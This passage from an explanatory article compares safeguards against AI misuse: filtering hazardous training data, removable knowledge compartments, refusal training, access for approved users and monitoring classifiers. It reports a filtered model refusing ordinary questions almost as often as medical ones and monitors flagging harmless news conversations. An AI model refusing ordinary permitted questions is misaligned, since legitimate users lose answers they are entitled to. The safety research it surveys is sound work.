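A model can answer a question without indicating that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Rathi and Radford asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had an AI judge rate the answers. Correctness was 10 to 20 times lower after token filtering (the paper gives both figures), but the models still produced answers. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another listed heart disease as a possible cause of dry lips. A user with no medical training might believe the second answer.

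Developers can train a model to decline instead. When Rathi and Radford taught their models to refuse health questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused twice as many as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. They suggest that the task is easy because the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

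Ideally, a system with several closed compartments should also tell users which one they need. This may be harder, because the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, two subjects they had never learned. A separate classifier that has learned both could direct users to the right compartment, but it could also make the routing errors already described.

### Opening compartments for people who need them

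How much legitimate users lose depends heavily on who has access. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 legitimate questions need a closed virology module, and that approved users ask 150 of them. Only the other 50, or 0.5% of all legitimate questions, then get a worse answer. But those 50 may come from a small group who need virology every day, such as students, independent researchers and people at small companies. A self-taught biologist may have nobody to vouch for them the way an established laboratory can vouch for its staff. Approved users are also affected, because they have to apply and wait before they can use the module.

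These losses look acceptable for a narrow compartment. Few people need the most hazardous details of virology, and a developer can check those who do. A compartment around all of medicine or all of cybersecurity would affect far more people, including nurses and staff who defend hospital computers, and checking them all would be expensive. The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger when the classifier can separate the hazardous details from the rest of the subject.

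An operator can switch on GRAM's modules for approved users, but a filtered model has no module to switch on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use knowledge in a database that the provider connects to a filtered model only for trusted users. This could work because their filtered models were able to use relevant text when it was supplied with the question. The database would be easier to update than a module, but lookups can fail.

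Developers already filter training data. Maiwald and colleagues cite the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and report that many viral genomes or proteins were left out of the training data for two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none of the frontier developers who mentioned filtering harmful text had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much users of those developers' models have lost.

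Filtering is one of several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that all its members have published plans for preventing misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), a report by the research organisation GovAI, identifies five current practices: filtering the training data, further training after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and testing before release. It does not list removable compartments inside a model.

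Monitoring, which leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to stop people from misusing it, can also mistake harmless uses for dangerous ones. Anthropic found that a classifier it had deployed as a nuclear safeguard flagged some harmless conversations about current events. A further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. With the nuclear module closed, the model could answer questions about current events from the shared core without anyone judging the user's intentions, provided the developer had trained the core on nuclear politics. If the developer had mistakenly put news articles on that subject in the nuclear module, the user would need access to the module or a retrained core, and reviewing the conversation afterwards would not help.
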